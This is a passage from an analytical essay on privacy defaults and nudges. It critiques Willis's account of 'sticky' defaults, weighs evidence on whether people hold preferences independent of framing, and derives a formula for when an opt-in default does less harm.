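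There is less support for her argument that companies can get around even strict rules on how they present a default. The cookie experiments suggest that hiding an option matters far more than colour or order, and regulators can spot a missing button and ban banners that leave it out. Most people accepted cookies even on a neutral banner, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a company manipulated people into leaving the default.

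Some of Willis's examples also involve more than framing. After the Netherlands required consent for tracking, most Dutch websites put up cookie walls, and more than 90% of visitors agreed. A ban on misleading designs would not remove such walls. Willis also concedes that the overdraft rule may have led some banks to drop the fees, a benefit that counting the customers who switched would miss.

### Whether people have a preference without a frame

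Willis calls a default "too sticky" when people stay in it even though they would leave if they were well informed. This definition assumes that each person has a well-informed preference to compare with the choice she made. Psychologists and economists disagree about whether such preferences exist.

On one view, people construct their preferences when asked. Mertens and colleagues write that people often do this, using mental shortcuts, which is why presentation can affect the result. The Facebook price lists are strong evidence for this view. The theory that prices are orderly but partly arbitrary explains how people can give consistent prices without having had one in mind.

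People who hold the opposing view point to patterns that persist across frames. Facebook users ranked friends lists above likes whichever price list they saw. Cookie choices differed much more between people than between websites, and the researchers could sort users into three broad types. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, adds that whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. The nudge's success doesn't seem to depend on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or on whether anyone tells them about it.

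Neither set of evidence is decisive. People who share a sense that friends lists are sensitive can produce a stable ranking without having a dollar value in mind. Someone who accepts cookies on every site may have a firm preference or a firm habit, and it is hard to distinguish the two with a model that sorts people by their clicks. But a frame can shift the average without affecting everyone. An estimated 58% of the gift card shoppers would have picked the same card wherever they started, so the disagreement is mainly about the other 42%.

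If those people do have an underlying preference, a default should match it as often as possible and avoid the costlier mistake. Let q be the share of people who would choose to share after proper thought. Let H be the harm of enrolling someone who would have refused, and B the benefit lost by leaving out someone who would have agreed. If the same fraction of each group never changes the default, the opt-in default does less damage when

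H / B > q / (1 − q).

With q at 60%, an opt-in default is better if wrongly enrolling someone is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly leaving someone out. With q at 90%, it has to be more than nine times as bad. The strength of the default effect cancels out of the comparison, so whether d is 0.12 or 0.68, which is disputed, affects how much the choice of default matters but not which default is better. This no longer holds if one group is more likely to switch. For example, if people who care about privacy look harder for the setting, an opt-out default does less harm than the formula implies.

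If people construct their preferences, q is hard to find at all. Even an active choice gives different values depending on its label. In the 2002 experiment, 88.5% of people agreed when the choice was labelled "Notify me" and 70.8% when it was labelled "Do NOT notify me". An opt-in default is justified only if wrongful enrolment is nearly eight times as bad as wrongful exclusion using the first figure, or about two and a half times as bad using the second. If neither label reveals a truer preference, there is no reason to prefer either threshold.

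On this view, a company can't defend an opt-out default by pointing out that most people kept it, and privacy advocates can't treat the low sharing rate under an opt-in default as proof of what people want, because the default helped to produce the result in both cases. The choice of default has to depend on other considerations, such as whether people can reverse the decision, who profits from it and whether it affects anyone who wasn't asked. Willis similarly suggests in a footnote that policymakers may need to weigh the social costs and benefits of tracking instead of trying to satisfy individual preferences.
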